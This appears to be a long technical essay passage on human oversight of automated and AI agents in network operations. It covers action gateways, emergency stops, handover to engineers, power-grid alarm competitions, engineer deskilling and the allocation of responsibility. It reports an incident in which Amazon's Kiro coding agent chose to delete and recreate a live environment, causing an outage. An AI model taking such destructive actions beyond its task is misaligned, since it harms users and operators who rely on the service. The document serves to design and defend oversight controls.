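Simultaneous requests cause another error. Suppose one agent asks to drain C while another asks to drain D. The gateway checks each request separately and allows it because it would leave each remaining cell with 87.5, but the two drains together leave three cells with 116.7 each. The gateway can prevent this by reserving capacity as soon as it allows the first drain, so that it evaluates the second as if C were already drained.

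A limit on the result is often safer than a limit on one kind of action. The rule "No more than one drain at a time" doesn't stop an agent from cutting a second cell's share of traffic to zero or shutting down its servers. The rule "At least four of the five cells must be serving traffic" prohibits every way of taking a second cell out of service, including ways nobody has thought of.

### Moving a risky request to a person

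Before Actus lets an agent act alone, it scores the risk using the current state of production. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the assessment covers deployments in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget (the amount of failure its targets allow over a period). If the score is high or the state is abnormal, Actus moves the request from L3 to L2, and the drain needs an engineer's approval.

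This demotion applies to one request. The agent can still drain another cell by itself an hour later, when the load has fallen. Losing authority for a whole class of actions after repeated failures is a separate, slower process.

An awkward side effect of demotion is that many requests can become risky at once. If a regional failure at the evening peak leads agents to request 30 drains, the gateway could send all 30 to the same engineer. At two minutes each, the last would wait an hour. The gateway should group requests that have the same apparent cause so that the engineer can decide on them together.

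The gateway should refuse some requests outright instead of sending them to an engineer. Draining the last healthy cell is almost never right, but a hurried engineer could still click "allow". A person should be able to approve draining a cell even if that takes the others to 92%, because it may be the best choice available. A team should write separate rules for actions that need approval and actions that the gateway refuses from anyone, with a slower procedure for changing the second set.

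The gateway also cannot check whether the agent's diagnosis is correct. Suppose a database fault causes errors at night, when every cell is at 60, and the agent blames cell C. Actus would allow the request because it concerns an open incident, leaves plenty of capacity and conflicts with nothing. The remaining cells could handle the load, but users would still see errors. The limits contain the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but a person or another system still has to find the right one.

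### What an emergency stop does

Google's "Red Button" has three functions. The first withdraws L3 permission across the company but lets the agents keep investigating and proposing actions, which is useful when engineers doubt the agents' judgement. The second blocks new actions, which is useful when engineers need production to stay unchanged. The third pauses actions already in progress, and it needs more care. A drain that stops after moving 40% of the traffic does little harm, but a rule change that stops after reaching half of a network's routers can leave the two halves sending packets back and forth. Each action in the registry therefore needs defined points at which it can stop safely.

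OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks models running across the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places such controls alongside sandboxes, closed environments that contain models during research.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, and noticing the problem can take much longer. TechSpot reported that, in August 2026, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could dismiss the alert within another 30. At those limits, the time from detection to halt would be an hour and 35 seconds. The newer system may have shortened the earlier stages too, but a team that quotes a stopping time should say which event it is measured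 from.

Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on what the system controls. In that time, a drain that moves a tenth of a cell's traffic each minute would move about 6% of the traffic, while the sending-rate controller would make 7,000 decisions. Halting a model's output also doesn't recall commands it has already sent.

Control Room stops model output if Control Room itself fails. That is a good choice for research, where an interrupted job mainly wastes time and computing power. It would be a bad choice for the sending-rate controller if stopping the model left nothing to set the rate. In a network, stopping the model should hand control to a basic controller, as in Simplex.

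Releasing a stop can also be dangerous. Before an outage at OpenAI on 4 March 2026, a circuit breaker had paused some operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing adjustments based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, OpenAI reports, the queued changes all ran at once and took many of the programs that serve its models out of service. Errors and delays lasted about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned capacity by hand. OpenAI is adding safeguards against large batches of queued actions after a long pause. For a team with a stop button, the simplest rule is to discard whatever the agents requested before or during the pause and have them investigate again.

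### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025 that led to a public dispute about an agent's permissions. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes both sides of the dispute. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes to a live system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

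The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee said there had been at least two such production outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". The other involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

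Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it can do. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. According to GeekWire, Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

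These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because the newspaper's sources describe what Kiro chose to do and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, or whether someone had turned off approval requests.

If the newspaper's version is right, the limit that mattered was on which actions Kiro could take. With a registry that offered a restart or a rollback but no deletion, Kiro could not have chosen anything so drastic. Without that limit, a second engineer could still have refused the plan after seeing a dry run that listed what would be deleted and how long rebuilding would take.

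By Amazon's account, the limit that mattered was on access. If Kiro had used its own identity, with permissions only for the task, it would not have inherited the engineer's overly broad role. The engineer could still have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon's comparison with manual changes implies. Only a protection on the environment itself that blocks deletion by anyone would cover both cases. Amazon came close to making this point about separate outages in its online shop, when it said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have" in the one incident that involved AI tools.

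AWS has since introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder thinks these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that simple user error was to blame, but a company would also tighten its controls after a user's mistake with access. As The Stack noted, Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Peer review is also a weaker limit than narrow permissions, because it works only if the peer reads the request.

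### Actions that are safe only on their own

A check on Kiro's one action could have stopped the deletion, but some of the worst failures involve several actions that would each pass a check.

Ordinary automation, with no AI in the decision, caused a much larger AWS outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that assign DynamoDB's traffic to load balancers. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans by updating the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses.

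Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in place. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began a clean-up that deletes old plans. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted while it was in use. This removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region. The automation couldn't repair the damage, and engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses.

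A dry run of either action alone would have shown nothing wrong, because it is reasonable to apply a plan that was newer when checked and to delete one that is many generations old. The Enactor needed to repeat its check as it wrote the change, and the clean-up needed a rule against deleting the plan in use. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

Belter and Głąbowski's September 2026 review works through a similar problem in a hypothetical mobile network, where three controllers share the same radio equipment. One saves energy, one predicts traffic and adds capacity, and one protects service quality. When traffic is low, the energy controller proposes switching off carrier X, one of the radio channels. The proposal assumes that demand will stay below a threshold, that the remaining capacity is enough, and that no other controller needs the carrier. All three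 assumptions are true when the assurance layer, which serves as the gateway, approves the action.

Then the traffic controller predicts a surge and requests more capacity. Neither controller has made a mistake, but the approval to switch off carrier X no longer makes sense. The assurance layer checks the command again before execution and changes it to reduce the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available for the surge.

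To make such a check possible, Belter and Głąbowski record each decision as d = (a, α, δ), where a is the action, α is the set of assumptions behind it and δ is the set of things it depends on. The decision is valid at time t only if

State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The current state must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be roughly unchanged. For a drain of cell C, the assumptions in α might be that C is still failing, that the other cells are below 72% and that all four are in service. The approval lapses when one of these stops being true, even ten seconds after the engineer gives it.

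A neural network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so the assurance layer has to get them elsewhere. Belter and Głąbowski suggest starting with rules set by the operator and a record of conditions at the time of the decision, which explanation tools and past results can supplement. Where the list is incomplete, they would treat a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. Applied literally, this rule would invalidate almost every decision, because traffic measurements change constantly. A team has to choose how much each measurement may change, and Belter and Głąbowski offer no method for choosing.

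When two actions conflict, the layer can modify, delay or reject one of them, or reverse it if it has already happened. The controller with the higher priority prevails. Priority depends on how critical the service is, how urgent the action is and the operator's policies. If there is no time to work out a solution, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed. This default is riskier than the one in Simplex, because a higher priority doesn't make an action safe.

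Time is a real constraint here. The deciding, the checking and the execution must all fit inside one cycle of the loop:

T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control

In O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile networks, the faster control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second. If a 10-millisecond loop spends six milliseconds on the decision and two on carrying it out, two remain for all the checks. The number of pairs of controllers to compare also grows, from 45 with ten controllers to 4,950 with a hundred. Belter and Głąbowski propose comparing only controllers that share a resource and moving the deeper analysis out of the loop.

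They haven't built or measured any of this, and they list the delay it would add as a question for experiments. Without waiting for the full scheme, a team can let approvals expire, repeat checks just before execution, and allow only one controller at a time to change a given cell or carrier.

### When undoing a change is unsafe

Teams often accept a risky action because they can reverse it. Some actions can't be reversed, such as deleting data without a copy. Belter and Głąbowski point out that others need a different action to compensate for their effect. They recommend classifying each action before it runs and storing the previous state along with a procedure for restoring it. An agent shouldn't be allowed to take an action automatically if the action can't be reversed and there is no tested way to compensate for it.

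Even a reversible change becomes harder to undo as later changes accumulate. Suppose release 40 broke the checkout service and engineers have added 25 changes since, including a fix for a security hole. Going back to release 39 would repair checkout but reopen the hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and expect it to grow as AI tools produce changes faster. They recommend feature flags, which turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running, and they also want AI tools to write and release targeted repairs. Where a flag exists, it is safer than a repair written during an outage, because the repair is a new change that nobody has seen running.

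Restoring a service can overload the systems that have to start up again. In the October outage, AWS recovered its database at 2:25 a.m., and the system that manages its physical servers then tried to renew its connections with all of them. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines selectively, and the connections weren't all back until 5:28 a.m. On a smaller scale, a drained cell that has lost the data it kept in fast memory may fail again if all its traffic returns at once, so the gateway should bring the traffic back in steps.

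Automatic reversals can also repeat in a loop. Later that morning, AWS's health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between failing and healthy, so the automation kept removing equipment from service and putting it back. This increased the load on the health-check system, and further automatic failovers then removed working capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 by turning off the automatic failovers. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove through these failovers. For cell drains, requiring approval for a second drain on the same service within a day or two already breaks the loop.

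An undo should therefore pass through the gateway like any other action and be checked against current figures. There is good reason to restore old routing rules automatically in the first few minutes after a change, because they were working until then. By the next day, another team may have built on the new rules, so the automatic undo should have expired. After a drain, conditions can change within an hour. If cell C is still returning errors on 6% of its requests when rising traffic pushes the other four cells to 96%, putting C back sends some users to a faulty cell, and leaving it out risks overloading the others. Neither choice is within the team's limits, so the gateway has to hand the decision to an engineer.

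## Returning control to people when the automation fails

An engineer called about cell C while the other four cells are at 96% of capacity may have been asleep a minute earlier. The software has to hand control to the engineer, who eventually has to hand it back, and either handover can go wrong at several points.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system recognises that it is out of its depth | It keeps trying remedies, or is confident in a wrong diagnosis, and never calls anyone |
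| It warns someone | The alert reaches the wrong team, or arrives among fifty others |
| It passes on what it knows | The record is too long to read in time, or omits a change the agent made |
| The person works out what is happening | They understand the fault but don't know which cells are already drained |
| The person acts | Their login doesn't work, or the agent is still running and undoes the repair |
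| The person gives control back | The agent resumes with old information and reverses what the engineer did |

### How much time a takeover needs

A takeover succeeds only if the person finishes before the harm occurs:

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the four cells will run out of capacity in 15 minutes. The engineer needs five minutes to notice the alert and open a laptop, eight to understand the situation and four to act. That makes 17 minutes, which is two minutes too long, so the handover fails. If a good summary from the agent cuts the time needed to understand the situation to four minutes, the total falls to 13 and the engineer finishes with two minutes to spare.

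A two-minute margin is thin. If people need seven minutes to understand the problem on a bad night, the total is 16 minutes and the cells overload. A team should use its slow times from drills in the formula, not its averages. It can also lengthen the time until harm, for example by turning off an optional feature that uses a lot of capacity.

The margin also limits how long the agent may work alone. AI Operator starts a new investigation if its first mitigation doesn't clear the alert, which is sensible when there is time. Here the engineer needs 13 of the 15 minutes, so the agent has to call within two. It can keep investigating while the engineer wakes up, but if it calls only after a failed six-minute attempt, the engineer has at most nine minutes left.

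Making a takeover easier can also change how often people attempt one. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a system that passes control between an AI and a person. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, people spent less time in control, and the average number of incidents rose from about 5.1 to 6.2 in runs that began with the AI in charge. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, but the direction is plausible, because an engineer who has to request three permissions before intervening will tend to let the agent run a few minutes longer.

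The sending-rate controller can fail too quickly for an engineer to read even the shortest summary and respond. If it exceeds the link's capacity by 10 megabits a second, it fills a queue of 1,000,000 bits in a tenth of a second. Control therefore has to pass to an automatic fallback, such as the basic controller in Simplex, and the engineer decides later whether the learned controller should run again.

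Bainbridge made the same distinction for process plants. She argued that if a failure can develop within seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't build one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of degrading gracefully.

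### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A fallback needs a trigger. Simplex switches to its fallback when the next action could lead to an unsafe state, which requires a model of what is safe. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) instead uses a learned controller's own uncertainty as the trigger. The controller runs a local electricity grid.

The method separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from changes in the grid itself, such as clouds passing over solar panels or prices moving, and more data wouldn't remove it. The other comes from having little or no training data on some conditions, such as a heatwave or a cyberattack. To estimate this second kind, the method produces several predictions of an action's long-run result and measures how much they differ. If the difference passes a threshold, a slower and more conservative optimiser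 takes over.

This is a sensible way to distinguish familiar variation, such as a windy day, from unfamiliar conditions, but Zhang tested it only in simulation, and predictions from similar models can agree and still be wrong. A team that uses such a trigger still needs the usual limits on load and delay.

### The 2021 power-grid competition

Operators of large transmission grids have minutes rather than milliseconds to respond, so an early warning can be enough. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition with 100 participants that RTE, the French transmission grid operator, and several research partners ran to test this idea. Each entry was a software agent that ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps through 24 week-long scenarios. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. The agent could reroute power or change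 generator output, and it lost the scenario if any customers lost supply.

A new alarm let an agent warn an imaginary operator that the agent might be about to fail, and in which of three areas. Each alarm used one point of the operator's "attention budget", which held at most three points and recovered 1.5 points a day. An agent that sent three alarms in a row therefore had to wait 16 hours before it could send another.

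The ideal warning came 35 minutes before the failure, and anything between 10 and 60 minutes counted. Later than that, an operator couldn't study the problem; earlier, the warning was too vague to be useful. If L is the lead time in minutes, the published formula for a valid warning is

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An agent that kept the grid running all week got 100 points, and one that failed without a valid warning got −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

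The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Most of the misses were due to timing. All three of the winner's misses and three of the runner-up's four were warnings given just ten minutes before the blackout, often straight after the opponent had disconnected an important line. The runner-up's other miss was a warning given 75 minutes before the blackout.

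The agents were worse at locating the trouble. The individual scores that Marot and colleagues list fit their formula only if the timing error is squared. Assuming it was, only one of the nine valid warnings identified the right area, and an operator who trusted any of the other eight would have started looking in the wrong third of the grid.

### Why mostly rule-based alarms won

The winning agent searched up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would relieve an overloaded line, using a neural network to predict the effects quickly. It raised an alarm only if the search found nothing, and then raised no further alarms for at least three steps. The alarm rule was simple, but an agent's failure to find a solution is good evidence that it needs help.

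The runner-up's alarm rule was based mainly on overloads and disconnected lines, whether or not the agent could deal with them. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, compared with the winner's 0.63, and had too little budget for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. The runner-up also trained a model to predict when an alarm was appropriate, but this added only a few points in validation tests. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the third-placed team based its warnings on the search tree it already used to plan ahead.

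The competition's winner also ran the grid at the lowest cost, so its alarms alone don't explain its win. In a follow-up test, Marot and colleagues attached an alarm to two agents and counted how many of 24 month-long scenarios got a successful warning. The results suggest that simple alarm rules work less well as agents improve.

| Alarm rule | Agent that does nothing | Agent that searches for remedies |
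|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| Also warn if losing one more line would cause a large overload | 21 | 13 |

An overload almost guarantees failure if nobody acts on it. But a capable agent resolves most overloads, so a rule that raises an alarm whenever there is an overload produces false alarms and uses up the alarm budget. The failures that remain also have less obvious causes. Marot and colleagues expected learned alarms to eventually do better than this rule.

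No human took over from an agent in this competition. The attention budget represented the human operator, and the scenario ended when the grid failed. The results therefore measure whether agents can warn in time, but not whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice would have saved the grid. In two scenarios, the agents' last alarms were well timed partly by luck, because the agents had no budget left to send another.

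### What later work on grids has added

In 2021, an agent running a power grid had to predict when it would fail, even though the cause might be a random line failure that hadn't happened yet. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains that a 2023 competition instead required the agent to warn if it might not cope with losing a line in the next hour. The scoring code in Grid2Op, the simulator, adds or subtracts points only when a line is attacked or the grid blacks out.

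It is fairer to ask the agent whether the system could handle another cell failure than to ask it to predict one, and the answer gives engineers a more useful warning. With cell C drained and the other four at 87.5% of capacity, nothing is overloaded. But if one more cell failed, the remaining three would need about 117% of their capacity. An engineer who gets this warning can add capacity before anything else breaks.

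Artelys, a French optimisation company, reports that its agent finished first with 64.96 points to the runner-up's 64.11. The runner-up scored higher on both running costs and renewable energy, but Artelys won because of its higher warning score, 61.13 to 48.97, which shows that by then good warnings could decide a result.

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to predict an agent's failure. They collected about 40,000 failures from three agents and used each model to predict whether the grid would survive or fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best model classified these four outcomes correctly 82% of the time and distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time.

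These figures would look worse in a control room because failures are rare in practice, whereas half of the test cases were failures. If 10 in every 1,000 tense moments led to a failure, and the model correctly classified 87% of both failures and non-failures, it would catch about nine failures and raise about 129 false alarms. That is far more false alarms than an attention budget of three points would allow. A five-minute warning would also be too late under the 2021 rules.

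Lehna and colleagues also found that the largest group of failures, 39% of the total, happened on an unusually rearranged grid, with an average of five or six substations switched away from their starting layout. An operator who took over would face a fault in a network that no longer looked familiar. For a data centre, this is a reason to list every change the agent has made at the top of its handover note.

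Researchers have begun to prepare tests with people. AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has written protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Its open-source assistant includes alarms that predict an agent's failure, and according to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*, the parts were due to be integrated on a machine at RTE in April 2026. GridOptions, which is already in use and which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room, is more modest. It presents options to the operator, so it never has to hand back control.

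### Passing on the investigation

When AI Operator gives up on an incident, it calls an engineer and at the same time posts its investigation history in the platform Google's engineers use for incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this lets the engineer continue the investigation rather than restart it. Google also stores a trace of every run in a database, so an engineer can check what the agent did without relying on the model's account. The trace is useful because a language model can lose track of a long investigation, which is also why Google limits how much text each step uses.

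Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much time the history saves, and a full history may not save any in the first few minutes. An agent that ran several investigations at once might leave 40 pages. The engineer in the 15-minute example has four minutes to read, so the top of the record needs a note that fits on a phone screen. For cell C, it might contain:

- the deadline: the other four cells reach 100% at about 19:45;
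- the agent's changes: C drained at 19:12 and still drained, nothing else touched;
- the observations: errors on C began at 19:02, four minutes after a new release;
- what the agent ruled out, with a link to the evidence for each;
- who has control: the agent has stopped acting and will only answer questions.

The agent's preferred explanation should come after the observations. The agent called for help because it couldn't solve the problem, so its explanation may be the reason it failed, and an engineer who reads that explanation first may make the same mistake. The last item prevents the engineer and the agent from both moving traffic and each mistaking the other's changes for part of the fault.

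### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Good notes don't help an engineer who can't reach the system. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. In the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, Richard (2022), an engineer at Facebook's owner, Meta, traces the outage, which involved no AI, to commands that staff issued during routine maintenance on the routers connecting the company's data centres.

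According to Facebook, an engineer ran a command to assess spare capacity on its network, but the command disconnected every data centre instead. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's domain name servers, which the rest of the internet uses to find its services, could then no longer reach the data centres. They were programmed to treat this as a sign that they were faulty, so they withdrew the routes that led to them. The servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational", said Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's infrastructure chief, as quoted in Communications of the ACM.

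The engineers' main difficulty was getting access to the data centres, because they couldn't connect over either the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on the domain names that had vanished. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where physical security slowed them and the routers were designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. BTW Media points out that this account comes from Facebook, not an independent investigation, though little in it flatters the company.

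All of this counts toward the time to act in the formula. The four minutes in the example assume that the engineer can log in, can open the load balancer's console and still has permission to drain a cell. An agent failure can leave all of this access intact, but a network failure may remove it all at once, along with the chat system where colleagues would normally discuss the problem.

Automation adds a further dependency if it becomes the only way to make a change. AWS explains that in its October 2025 outage, deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying further updates, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Google routes its agents' changes through Actus, and a team that routed everyone's changes through a similar gateway would need another way to drain a cell when the gateway is broken. The team would need emergency credentials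 that don't depend on the gateway, a record of who used them, and a written procedure stored elsewhere. It should test this fallback every few months, since permissions can expire and procedures can go out of date without anybody noticing.

### Giving control back to the agent

Once the incident is over, someone has to decide that the agent can resume. A cleared alert isn't enough, because an engineer may have left cell C drained on purpose to preserve evidence. An agent that restarts with its old plan could treat the cell as idle and healthy and fill it with traffic.

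Before resuming, the agent should reread the current state, and the engineer should mark any change that must stay in place, with an expiry time. The agent's first few actions should require approval so that the engineer can stop it from undoing the repair and causing a second outage. The engineer should also name the fault that made the agent stop, because an agent that resumes the same work unchanged will probably fail the same way.

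### Is manual skill worth preserving?

All of these steps depend on an engineer who can still do the work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale, and think engineers should become "architects of AI safety" instead. Google expects AI to quadruple the volume of software changes, and people can't respond to incidents by hand at that rate.

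This is partly right, since nobody needs to stay quick at typing the command that drains a cell. But the same white paper leaves novel and complex incidents to people, and these demand the most skill. The new job also depends on experience from the old one, because Google's gold labels are only as reliable as the experts who verify them. An expert who has never worked through an outage will struggle to tell whether draining cell C fixed it or merely coincided with the repair. The current experts learned to tell the difference by working on the kinds of incidents that agents now handle.

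Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, adding that "if this suggestion is laughable", they must have simulator practice instead. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people understand little of it without practical exercises. Bainbridge also thought it odd to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to think for themselves when the procedures don't cover a situation. Automation also reduces operators' motivation. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

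Barry Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed Bainbridge's paper in 2017 and found that the problems it described were still unresolved. He wrote that a lack of occasional manual control had contributed to an aviation accident.

### Recent evidence from doctors and programmers

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

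That is a large drop in a short time, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain part of it. The skill involved, spotting a small shape in a moving picture, is also more like noticing an odd pattern on a graph than working out why a service is failing.

The doctors in the study continued to do some examinations without the AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the AI caused the decline, some unaided practice didn't prevent it, which should worry a team that plans to rely on occasional manual work.

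For programmers, the best evidence concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and let a random half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The assistant group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

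The experiment was short and tested people immediately, so it can't show what they would know after a year. But it is directly relevant to engineers who join after a handover and have no earlier skill to fall back on. A newcomer who approves an agent's diagnoses for six months may be in much the same position as the assistant group. The finding about explanations also suggests an easy precaution, having newcomers write down their own diagnosis before they open the agent's.

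Neither study involved network engineers or a takeover under time pressure. Together they are evidence that Google's position is riskier than Papapanagiotou and colleagues suggest, but they don't show how fast engineers would lose their diagnostic skill or how much practice would preserve it.

### Drills, manual shifts and simulators

A team can keep its engineers in practice in three main ways. Network operations provides little direct evidence for ranking them, so the comparison rests partly on evidence from other fields and on what each method leaves out.

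| Method | Main cost | Evidence for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills on the live service or a close copy | Staff time, preparation, and some risk to users | Facebook credited earlier drills with helping it restore services safely | Failures nobody thought to rehearse |
| Scheduled manual shifts | Slower repairs of routine faults | Bainbridge's argument and Strauch's accident evidence; the colonoscopy result is a warning that a little may not be enough | Rare and severe faults |
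| Simulator practice | Building the simulator and updating it as the service changes | Bainbridge cites experiments in which simple simulators taught some kinds of fault detection | Faults the designers don't know about |

A team of six that spends half a day on drills every quarter uses roughly 96 hours of staff time a year, plus preparation. If the same team handles five daytime drains a month by hand and each takes about three minutes longer than the agent would, the affected users get about 180 more minutes of errors over the year, and each engineer gets ten real cases. For drains, a team gives up less by starting with manual work. That work has to include the diagnosis, because carrying out the agent's choice is the least important part to practise.

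Drills are the better way to test access and coordination. Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. That experience helped engineers bring everything back without overloading the power supply or the servers. But it had never simulated the failure that actually occurred, the loss of the entire network between its data centres. A team with an agent should hold at least one drill a year with the agent, the gateway and the usual login all switched off.

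Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. For example, a spreadsheet that shows how load moves between five cells would teach a newcomer why a second drain is dangerous. Learning to diagnose a fault that develops over time takes more, such as a replay of an old incident that shows each log only when it would have appeared. Replays are also the safest way to practise handling two cells failing together. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training sessions should teach general strategies, such as checking recent changes and protecting spare capacity first, instead of one correct answer for each scenario.

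The right mix differs between the examples. Engineers still approve every change to a routing policy, and they can keep their skill by drafting some themselves. The sending-rate controller has no manual skill to maintain, so a simulator session on reading delay graphs and a drill in switching thousands of connections to the older controller would cover what a person might have to do.

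## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties of oversight

If an agent drains the wrong cell at two in the morning, even a well-practised engineer may be asleep. Since nobody approved the drain, the engineer can blame the agent, the agent's developers can blame the team that switched it on, and that team can blame the company that supplied the language model. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that delegating decisions in critical infrastructure blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. A team can avoid much of this confusion by deciding who is responsible for what before it removes the approval step. EU law also requires human oversight, but only of some systems.

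### Who answers for an action nobody approved

The drain needed no human approval because somebody had already approved a rule letting the agent drain cells on its own. That person owns the rule and should answer for the actions it allows, which means explaining them and changing the rule if necessary. Whether anyone deserves blame and whether the company owes its customers compensation are separate questions.

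Suppose a database fault misleads the agent into draining a healthy cell at night, with every cell at 60% of capacity. The rule allowed the drain, so the rule's owner must decide whether the agent should need stronger evidence before it acts. If the cells had been at 80%, the rule would not have allowed the drain, and the people who maintain the gateway would have to explain why it did not block the action. If the on-call engineer had ignored a call from the gateway, the engineer would be responsible for ignoring the call, but still not for the drain.

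For the sending-rate controller, the owner is responsible for releasing a version and setting its limits, since nobody can take responsibility for each decision separately. Sharma and Pursiainen call a similar arrangement "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the system acts within them. They recommend it mainly for crises, but it also describes the role of the owner of a routine permission.

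### What to write down before the approval step goes

The owner needs a short document for each class of action. For night-time drains, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class of action | Drain one cell of the checkout service, moving a tenth of its traffic each minute |
| Owner | One named manager, with a named deputy |
| Conditions | Between 22:00 and 06:00, with an open incident, all five cells in service, each below 72% of capacity, and no other drain in the past 48 hours |
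| Evidence | Results of the trials and drills, and what they left out (two cells failing together) |
| Who may widen it | The owner and the head of reliability, jointly and in writing |
| Who may revoke it | The owner, any on-call engineer, or the gateway after two bad drains in a week |
| Review date | 1 March 2027. If nobody renews the permission, every drain needs approval again. |

Widening the permission requires two people because the owner may be under pressure to cut costs or night calls. One person can revoke it, since an unnecessary revocation adds only a few minutes to each drain. The permission should also lapse if the owner changes jobs and no successor accepts it, or if the service changes, because the load limit depends on the number of cells.

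The owner shouldn't be the only person who judges the permission. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The code separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to a team that only runs a network, but the separation is worth copying. A team of six could ask an engineer from another team to check the evidence before each renewal.

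Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's autonomy levels and its gateway in detail, but they do not say who owns each class of action or when a permission expires. A team that copies Google's design has to specify both.

### Records that link an action to a person

Investigators need three kinds of record: who acted, what happened and on what authority, and how that authority has changed.

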